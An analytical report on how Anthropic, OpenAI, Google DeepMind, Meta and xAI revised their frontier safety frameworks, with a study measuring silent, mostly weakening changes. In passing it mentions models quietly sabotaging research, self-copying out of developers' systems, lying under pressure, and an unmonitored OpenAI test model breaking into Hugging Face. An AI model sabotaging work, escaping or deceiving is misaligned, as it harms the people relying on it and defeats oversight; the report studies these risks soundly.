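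Version 3.0 had already removed the lower of the two previous AI research thresholds, which covered automating entry-level work. Under version 2.2, if a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to show how it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 requires a similar argument under a new heading about sabotage, which applies when a company relies heavily on its models and gives them access to sensitive systems. Anthropic already uses its models extensively, so it may well have to make this argument sooner. The change also means that the company no longer has to answer the question it had found difficult on 10 February.

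The remaining threshold concerns models that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Under version 3.0, a model met this threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, which is easier. Doubling productivity does not double progress if, for example, researchers are still limited by the same amount of computing power.

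In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic wrote on its updates page that this did not significantly change the substance, but in the changelog it mentioned "some substantive changes" to match the original intent. The chosen reading fits the old sentence better, so version 3.1 clarified the threshold, but it also ruled out an interpretation under which Anthropic would have had to act sooner.

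The current text explains doubling with an example. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling would mean making two such years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Version 3.4 also addressed the case where AI tools double the rate of progress but only offset a slowdown. Suppose progress would fall from ninefold to threefold a year without the tools, but they keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate, because ninefold growth equals two years of threefold growth (3 × 3), yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is reasonable given that purpose, since the pace in this example might simply continue. But the company would depend on AI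 for half of its progress, and the steady pace would not reduce the risk that the models were quietly sabotaging the work.

Anthropic has also changed the baseline from the rate of progress between 2018 and 2024 to two rates that progress must now exceed: the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen, both without significant help from AI. If progress sped up after 2024 for reasons other than help from AI, a model has to achieve more to reach the threshold. Anthropic must also "observe or expect" the faster progress, whereas before it only had to determine that a model could produce it.

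Together, these edits raise the part of the threshold that concerns acceleration. However, under the current text, a model also qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, even if overall progress does not accelerate. This second criterion limits how far the threshold has risen.

### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic revised its higher weapons threshold in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". The changelog does not mention a direction, and the two wordings differ in several ways:

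| | Version 3.0 | Since version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How much help | Significant help to make or obtain weapons and use them | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, from design to use |
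| How much damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with what | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The required level of help is now higher, because a model could speed up a weapons team considerably without being able to replace its most valuable member. The required damage is lower, because a weapon as destructive as COVID-19 now counts and previously did not. The fixed baseline is an improvement because it guards against risk creep. Overall, the threshold is higher for a model that gives substantial help but falls short of a top specialist, and lower for one that could replace the specialist but only for weapons on the scale of COVID-19.

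Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic published its safety test results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in a system card. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the novel weapons threshold. It reached the same judgement about the threshold in a July system card.

The admission about Mythos 5 sounds a lot like the old wording, which included "significantly" helping threat actors as one of its conditions. Mythos 5 still might not have crossed the old threshold, which also required damage far beyond COVID-19. But the edit changed what the company had to decide about this model, from whether it gave significant help to whether it could replace a rare expert. A developer might make such an edit to avoid a finding, or because testing a powerful model showed that the old question was badly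 put. The dates would look the same either way.

Anthropic had less to gain from the edit than it would have a year earlier. Under its current policy, if a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic commits to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to write policy recommendations for detecting the threat, but it does not have to hold the model back. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

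### The Frontier Compliance Framework

In December 2025 Anthropic published a second document containing thresholds, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and other regulations. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary view of best practice. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for which the Responsible Scaling Policy has no thresholds.

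Anthropic has revised the compliance framework three times, each time within about two weeks of a new version of the voluntary policy. Zhu reproduces the changelog. On 2 March 2026, six days after version 3.0 of the policy took effect, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments" and added early tiers for harmful manipulation. On 8 June it revised the thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons, citing the reasons it gave in the voluntary policy. On 24 July it revised the AI research threshold again to match version 3.4.

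The June revision came 13 days after version 3.3 and one day before the system card for Mythos 5. During those 13 days, Anthropic's voluntary policy had the new weapons threshold and its legal framework did not. Aligning the two before a major release is routine, and without the change the company might have had to assess Mythos 5 against two different definitions. But the revision also added the looser requirement on how much help a model must give to meet the threshold to the legally binding framework just before the company published its judgement of Mythos 5.

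Anthropic did not state in any of the three changelog entries whether a threshold went up or down. For the two revisions that followed the voluntary policy, readers can compare versions of that policy instead. They have no similar document for the 2 March changes, which affected every category, including cyberattacks. When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed all three earlier versions of the compliance framework from the site that hosts it, so readers who had not saved a copy could not check what had changed.

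## What have OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI changed?

OpenAI and Meta have each published two versions of their frameworks, Google DeepMind four and xAI five. All four have loosened some commitments and tightened others. OpenAI's changes have mattered most so far, because in 2026 it became the first of the four to announce that a model had reached the highest level in its framework.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision

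OpenAI rewrote almost every provision between OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2 ends with a change log of twelve items, which covers some of the loosened commitments and omits others:

| Obligation | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | What the change log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a High model | With safeguards, the model must score "medium" or below | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The new way of judging safeguards, with a reason |
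| Developing a Critical model | With safeguards, the model must score "high" or below | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | A general reference to new safeguard guidelines |
| Tracking persuasion | One of four tracked categories | Not tracked | The removal |
| Relaxing safeguards because a rival's are weaker | No provision | Allowed under conditions, but OpenAI's must stay more protective than the rival's | The new provision |
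| Testing adapted models | Tests to catch "any non-trivial capability change" | Adapted models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" | Nothing |
| Giving outsiders access | "Continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Nothing |

#### High and Critical models

Under the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each risk category, once without safeguards and once with them. If a model was rated high for cyberattacks without safeguards, OpenAI could release it only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below.

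OpenAI dropped the second score in version 2. In the change log, it called re-running the same capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". The criticism was reasonable, because a model trained to refuse questions about weapons will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge, even though someone with a good jailbreak might still get the answers. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately and asks whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides, much as before.

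OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for this judgement in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new process is more thorough, but outsiders can hold the company to less, because the Beta set a limit on the remaining risk and version 2 does not. An online essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the clearer structure and the new attention to misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. But it objects that OpenAI never states how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

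Version 2's rule for Critical models is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified the necessary safeguards. A company can specify a safeguard without having built it, so this rule is not necessarily stricter than the Beta's, though it sounds stricter. OpenAI also promises in version 2 that safeguards will sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a specification would not be enough by itself. However, version 2 gives examples of safeguards only for High models. OpenAI left the Critical ones for a later update, which it expected to make before any model reached that level.

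Version 2 also moved the thresholds themselves, in both directions. Under the Beta, a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Version 2 requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which lowers the threshold and so makes the commitment stricter. In biology, OpenAI raised the Critical threshold. A model that could enable anyone at all to create a known weapon was Critical under the Beta but would be only High under version 2.

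OpenAI also raised the Critical threshold for AI research. The Beta's example was a model that could, by itself, find and confirm a way to train models with half the computing power. Version 2 requires either a superhuman research scientist or a fivefold speed-up in progress that lasts several months. OpenAI explained in the change log that Critical now means a "qualitatively new threat vector", which fits the biology edit, but it did not list any of these wording changes there.

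#### Persuasion and other dropped categories

Under the Beta, a model reached the High level for persuasion if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in version 2 because it did not fit the new criteria for tracked risks, which include causing severe harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and through investigations of influence operations.

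Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking persuasion itself. The old Critical level supports his case, because a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could presumably talk some people into causing severe harm. OpenAI's reasoning is stronger for the old High level, where the likely damage is to elections and is hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

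OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation in a separate document for regulators, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), but it has not restored persuasion to the Preparedness Framework. Even an announced removal can go unnoticed. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* still listed harmful persuasion among the Preparedness Framework's categories.

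OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. It moved both to a list of research topics with no High or Critical levels. It said it could not fully study the nuclear risk because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and it considered the threat from self-copying too poorly understood to track. Under the Beta, a model that could copy itself out of OpenAI's own systems would have been Critical. Under version 2, OpenAI plans to respond to a self-copying model by making self-copying a tracked category again.

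#### The competitor clause

OpenAI's competitor clause was new in version 2, although OpenAI described it in the change log as a way to "clarify our focus on marginal risk". The Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards on rival models, whenever it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough. A competitor's weak protections could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without the public acknowledgement that the clause requires. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal the comparison.

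#### Adapted models and outside testing

A footnote covers adapted models, which OpenAI makes by distilling a larger model (training a smaller one to imitate it), fine-tuning it (training it further) or quantising it (storing its weights less precisely). If the original model was below the High threshold, OpenAI will ordinarily take no additional safety measures for the adapted one unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

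This is sensible for quantised models, which are usually slightly worse than the originals. It is riskier for fine-tuned models, because developers often fine-tune a model to make it better at something. OpenAI might not know that a model had improved at a dangerous task without testing for it. The Beta required tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled, but version 2 has no such trigger. Zhu found that OpenAI did not mention the footnote in its change log.

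OpenAI also made its promises of outside scrutiny more conditional. In the Beta, it said that qualified independent third parties would audit its test results and safeguards, and that it would continue to give researchers and governments access to models on release. In version 2, it promises independent tests of a model's capabilities only when it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Help Net Security reported that OpenAI still planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test GPT-6 Astra before release. But skipping those tests would have been much easier to reconcile with version 2 than with the Beta.

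To its credit, OpenAI describes some of the changes bluntly in the log. The Beta had recommended a safety drill at least once a year. One item in the log begins "Deprioritize safety drills", and OpenAI explains there that it preferred to keep testing its safeguards continuously.

### GPT-6 Astra and the new framework

OpenAI first had to apply its rules for Critical models in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, though it described the assessment as preliminary. Help Net Security reported that the company had paused all work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools.

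Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company's reason was that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. That explanation understates how much OpenAI changed the framework in 2025, though the High and Critical levels and the way decisions are made date from the Beta version.

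OpenAI was also responding to a security failure. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also published on 18 August, OpenAI wrote that the incident and the evidence about Astra had made its work on safeguards more urgent.

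OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying users and outside developers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. It admitted that this would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

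#### What the Beta would have required

Astra might not have been Critical under the Beta. OpenAI found that the model could exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, whereas the Beta referred to all software projects. But Astra might have qualified under the Beta's second test for Critical, which version 2 kept. That test was whether a model could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

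Either way, Astra would have been rated at least high, and OpenAI would have needed to bring it down to medium before release. At medium, a model can make a hacker much more productive but cannot do the most valuable parts of the job alone. OpenAI might have managed this, since the Beta let it count restricting a model to trusted users as a safeguard. But outsiders cannot check, because version 2 has no score for the model with its safeguards in place.

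If Astra had been Critical under the Beta, OpenAI could have continued only safety-related development until safeguards lowered the score to High. It would also have needed "dependable evidence" that Astra would not begin Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

The Beta includes a worked example close to Astra's case. In the example, staff discover a better way to prompt a model and predict that its successor will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops developing the successor until it has the necessary safeguards. The prediction alone triggers the pause, before anyone has trained a model with the capability.

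#### What version 2 required

Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not stop all of its work on Astra. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some frontier training, including for Astra and future versions, while it strengthened its controls. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for about two weeks on models intended for deployment, and that it put its largest training run on hold.

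Whether the partial pause was enough depends on when OpenAI's duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, the pause was not enough unless OpenAI had already specified the safeguards internally. If it began on 1 September, OpenAI had little left to specify, because it discussed the safeguards required for Critical models in the post where it designated Astra as Critical. The 25 days between the two announcements gave the company time to work out the safeguards before it confirmed the finding that required them.

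That was a good use of the time, since the rule is meant to get safeguards in place. But it also means that a duty to halt may have no practical effect if it starts only once a finding is confirmed. Version 2 partly addresses this by requiring additional safeguards for models that OpenAI predicts will become Critical, but the halt itself applies to models that have reached the threshold.

OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it does not seem to have done so publicly. When it designated Astra as Critical, it linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to its announcement of version 2. OpenAI did not break a promise, because "we expect to" is weaker than "we will", but it released its first Critical model under a framework that does not describe Critical safeguards in any detail.

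#### What the new version might require

OpenAI did not appear to have published the new framework by early October 2026, so it is too early to say whether it loosens or tightens the old one.

There are some signs that OpenAI may tighten its framework. On the day it announced the rewrite, the company made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models. The system checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. According to Constantin, it requires about 20 per cent more computing power. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also introduced stricter isolation for Astra and encrypted its checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. The company could make all of these measures requirements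 in the new framework.

OpenAI could also use the rewrite to raise the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If the definition changed from "many hardened real-world critical systems" to "nearly all" such systems, Astra might no longer be Critical, and OpenAI would be free to relax the protections it had just announced. There is no evidence that OpenAI plans to do this. It announced the rewrite two weeks before it designated Astra as Critical, and could have waited for a new definition, but it applied the old one.

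OpenAI will also have to consider its legal commitments. *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach and says it applies relevant parts of that approach to laws in California and the EU. If OpenAI changes the Preparedness Framework, it may also have to change this document for regulators.

### Google DeepMind

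Google DeepMind's most discussed edit removed a number from its first threshold for AI research. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model met this threshold if it sped up progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, published in September 2025, compares progress only with "historical rates". DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels but did not mention this change.

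The number was only an example, so DeepMind could always have decided that a smaller speed-up was substantial. But the example gave outsiders an idea of what the company meant, and the dates gave them a fixed baseline. Without the dates, it is unclear whether the threshold has risen or fallen. A model needs to achieve less if "historical rates" include the slower progress of earlier decades, and more if they include the faster progress of 2025.

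Another edit to the same sentence may be more important. In version 2.0, the threshold applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, and in version 3.0 to one that "has been used" in this way. Under a literal reading, DeepMind can no longer find that a model has reached the threshold until the acceleration has happened, whereas before it could have done so from tests alone.

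DeepMind loosened several procedures in version 3.0 as well. It had promised to update a safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, through red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. Now it "may" update the case if it considers this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a decision. A new provision lets DeepMind consider the risk from competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy its own.

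In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, DeepMind strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six, by Zhu's count. It also added a list of changes to the framework itself. A ratchet rule would have allowed most of this revision.

### Meta

Meta renamed its framework in April 2026, and in version 2 it changed the instruction for models that reach the High level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta's change log gives both phrases.

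The difference is smaller than the two phrases suggest. Under the old framework, Meta was also supposed to add safeguards to a High model until the risk was moderate, and it could presumably have released the model after that. Under the new one, it can deploy a High model only after confirming that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It must also have "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks, a requirement that does not appear in Zhu's extract from the old version. Meta has loosened the default, because a High finding now leads to a conditional release instead of a refusal, but it has also stated the condition more clearly.

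Meta was much less open about an earlier change. In February 2025 it published version 1.1 of its first framework, and by 28 March it had replaced the file with a different one, also called version 1.1. Zhu found two material changes in the new file and no account of either. One narrowed the scope of the whole framework. The original covered models that "match or" exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Meta deleted those two words, so a model that only matched the best existing one was no longer covered.

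This change could exempt a very capable model. If a rival's best system could help with a cyberattack and Meta built one that was equally capable, Meta's framework would not apply to it. Meta did not explain the edit. It may have thought that such a model would add little to the risk, which is the reasoning behind competitor clauses. Meta also kept the same version number, so someone who had saved the February file would have had no reason to download it again.

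Meta's other change was to the finding that would stop a release. It replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario", its term for a particular way a catastrophe might happen. Zhu judged this change material too, but it is less clear whether it loosened or tightened the commitment.

### xAI

xAI has not published an account of any of its four revisions. Readers have to compare the versions themselves, and they can only guess at the company's reasons.

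The clearest change is to xAI's rule about honesty. Under its December 2025 framework, xAI would deploy a system only if it had "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that measures how often a model lies when pressured to. In June 2026, xAI replaced this rule with a general process for deciding whether each identified risk is "acceptable", with some margin for safety.

The old limit was very lenient, since a model could lie in 49 per cent of the tests and still pass. The new process could be stricter, and it applies to more kinds of risk. But the old rule was one of the few in any framework that an outsider could have checked with a public test, and nobody outside xAI can check what the company finds acceptable. xAI had also said in December that it planned to add numerical limits based on other benchmarks, but six months later it had removed the only one it had.

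In an earlier revision, xAI weakened its commitment to outside testing. Its February 2025 draft framework promised external red-teaming of its safeguards, but the August 2025 version changed who would do the testing. Two days after publishing that version, xAI replaced the file under the same label and deleted "AISI", the abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from the sentence naming the organisations that had helped it choose topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu did not count the deletion as a material change because the sentence described past work rather than making a promise. It might have been a correction, but xAI did not say.

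### Which changes affected a particular model?

There is no public evidence that any of these four companies raised a threshold so that it could release a model that had already reached it, but some of the changes came closer than others to affecting real models.

xAI's honesty rule applied to every system it deployed, so removing the rule ended an obligation that covered its existing models. That would have freed a model only if one was about to fail the test. Zhu compared the wording of the frameworks and not the models' scores, so the comparison cannot settle this.

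OpenAI's 2025 revision came shortly before it had models at the High level. In version 2, the company wrote that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would be. Later that year, it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry. The revision had by then removed the requirement to bring a High model's score down to medium before release. It therefore changed the rules for a model that was soon to be released, though ChatGPT agent might have met the old requirement anyway.

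The other changes are not known to have affected any particular model. DeepMind did not connect its new threshold for AI research to any system. Meta did not name a model in its log entry on High models, and the deletion of "match or" would have mattered only for a model that equalled the best available without surpassing it. OpenAI has not announced any use of its competitor clause.

A rule that protected only covered systems would therefore have missed most of these edits. It would not have applied to OpenAI's rules for Critical models in April 2025, because OpenAI had no Critical models then. Yet those rules determined what the company had to do about Astra sixteen months later. Such a rule would apply to the new Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI is writing it with a Critical model already on the market.

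## How much of the change do companies disclose, and which way does it run?

Critics picked out most of the edits described so far, so these examples cannot show how often companies disclose their changes or whether most changes loosen a commitment. Answering those questions requires counting the changes across whole frameworks, which Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, did in *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 preprint.

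Zhu found that companies' own accounts fully identify only about a third of the material changes, and that about three-quarters of changes to existing commitments weaken them. Both figures held up fairly well when other coders repeated part of the work. Zhu's claim that companies are quieter about the commitments they weaken is less certain.

### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Nine were files that had replaced an earlier file without a change to the version label, and only Meta's contained material differences. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had published at least two labelled versions.

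Zhu's unit is the commitment, meaning any statement that the company does or will do something, from "must" down to "may". For each one, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it somewhere less binding. Together with the commitments that companies added, this made 710. A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

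- the scope of the commitment, such as the models or risks it covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to carry it out or check it
- how strongly it binds the company ("will" or "may")
- what the company will disclose
- what the company must do as a result

Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change counts as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or a specific group of commitments that includes it, but not the direction or substance of the change, as in Microsoft's log entry about "adjusting" how often it reviews its framework. Otherwise, the change is silent.

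The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. It comes in two forms, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a vague mention is good enough:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's 2025 revision contained 42 material changes. The company announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and made 10 silently. The strict rate of non-disclosure, which includes the partly announced changes, is 24 of 42, or 57 per cent. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 10 of 42, or 24 per cent. OpenAI announced the new competitor clause but not the weaker promise to give outsiders access.

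### How much the companies disclosed

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account that Zhu could compare with the text:

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
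| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them, so Zhu left their 88 material changes out of the rates. The rates therefore exclude the least open company. Counting all 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent.

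The rates also depend on how finely one divides a framework into commitments. If a company's changelog describes changes in broad terms, splitting one unmentioned commitment into three makes one silent change count as three. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation by section, counting a section as announced if the company's account identified any change in it. By this more forgiving measure, the strict rate falls to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

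Longer accounts were not reliably more informative. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but fully identified only 28 of the 86 changes. It omitted, among others, the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Companies that broke their accounts into more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern. Changelogs did slightly better than prose announcements (61 per cent against 70), but the difference could easily be chance.

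#### Changes to thresholds

Zhu classed 69 of the material changes under triggers and thresholds, and 60 of those came with an account. The strict rate for this category was 60 per cent, close to the average, and the lenient rate was 18 per cent, the lowest of Zhu's nine categories. Companies usually say something about a changed threshold, but often too little for a reader to tell how it changed. Google DeepMind's announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels is typical.

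Zhu noticed that companies repeatedly removed numbers from commitments in this category. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment of a model once its effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, had grown fourfold. Version 3.0 replaced this trigger with a schedule of Risk Reports. Anthropic announced the schedule but didn't mention that it had removed the trigger.

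The category containing the 69 changes also covers rules about when to run tests, and Zhu does not break it down by direction, so we can't tell how many of the 69 changes raised a threshold. The study also compares only texts, so it cannot show whether a company had a model close to a threshold when it made the change.

### Which way the changes run

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened, removed or moved the commitment, and the rest strengthened it. Loosening was more common than tightening in nine of the twelve revisions. The exceptions were Google DeepMind's latest revision, Meta's, and a small one by xAI. The overall share stays between 67 and 78 per cent when any one company is left out.

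Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became looser in one respect and stricter in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70 per cent.

The 75 per cent figure also leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, about 48 per cent of the changes loosened a commitment. Meta added 57 commitments and weakened or removed 11, so its framework may well have become stricter overall. The figure for existing commitments is still the relevant one for a ratchet rule, because a new promise to publish a report doesn't replace a promise to withhold a dangerous model.

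#### Are companies quieter about loosening?

On the strict reading, companies did not fully announce 70 per cent of the changes that loosened a commitment (130 of 187) and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one (28 of 54). Zhu suggests that organisations tend to highlight what they add and say less about what they loosen. This need not be deliberate, because the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

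On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears. Companies left out 33 per cent of the loosened commitments and 30 per cent of the strengthened ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap on the strict reading therefore comes mostly from partial announcements, which cover 37 per cent of the loosened commitments and 22 per cent of the strengthened ones. Companies seem about equally likely to mention either kind of change, but they are vaguer about loosening.

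Even this finding is uncertain. The gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but four of those seven contained at most four strengthened commitments each. The statistical test Zhu used also treats each change as independent, although changes in the same revision usually share a changelog and an author.

### How reliable are the figures?

Zhu designed the coding rules, held the hypothesis being tested and made the final decisions, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round of coding and ran the checks. This is awkward because Claude was assessing its own developer's disclosures, and Anthropic's two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. But Anthropic's strict rates, 56 and 67 per cent, fall on either side of the average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

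The coders agreed closely about which changes were material and the direction of those changes, but much less about whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. Zhu had two other Claude models re-code a sample of fifty commitments and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the 33 cases where the three-way choice arose, the models had scores of 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

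Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, and the strict rate depends on that distinction. The two models produced overall rates of 52 and 55 per cent for the sample, close to Zhu's 58. In an earlier check, Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, mainly because Zhu reclassified 84 changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. After the re-examination, the rates for loosening and tightening still differed by 18 points, down from 25.

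A larger limitation is that every material change counts the same. Zhu recorded Anthropic's giving up its promise to pause training as an announced weakening, with the same weight in the total as any other change. A company could therefore lower its rate by announcing many small changes while leaving out one large one. Zhu was also sometimes generous. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 did not mention that it had dropped its promise to delete a model's weights, but Zhu counted that change as announced because Anthropic had said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments".

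Anyone can find most silent changes by comparing the two versions, as Zhu did. Nobody has applied the same measure to other industries, so it is unclear whether 64 per cent is unusually high.

### Assessments of the frameworks themselves

Most other assessments grade a framework as it stands instead of tracking how it has changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could do much better by copying what others already do.

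Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many described the limit with words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. Such vague wording makes later loosening harder to detect, because a company can accept more risk without changing its policy's wording. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions, and warned that unless companies publish changelogs and explain their changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a retreat.

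These scores are a useful check on Zhu's count, because a company that promises little has little to weaken. Anthropic, which has the best score, accounts for 103 of the 230 commitments that Zhu recorded as weakened, removed or moved. Cohere accounts for none, because it has never revised its framework. Zhu's count alone could therefore make Cohere look like the more reliable company. But Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, not what companies do in practice, and they finished before the 2026 revisions.

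#### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader and more subjective assessment. In July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. In the safety frameworks area, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies had published no framework.

The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The Future of Life Institute's summary says reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the detailed findings attribute that remark to a single reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic.

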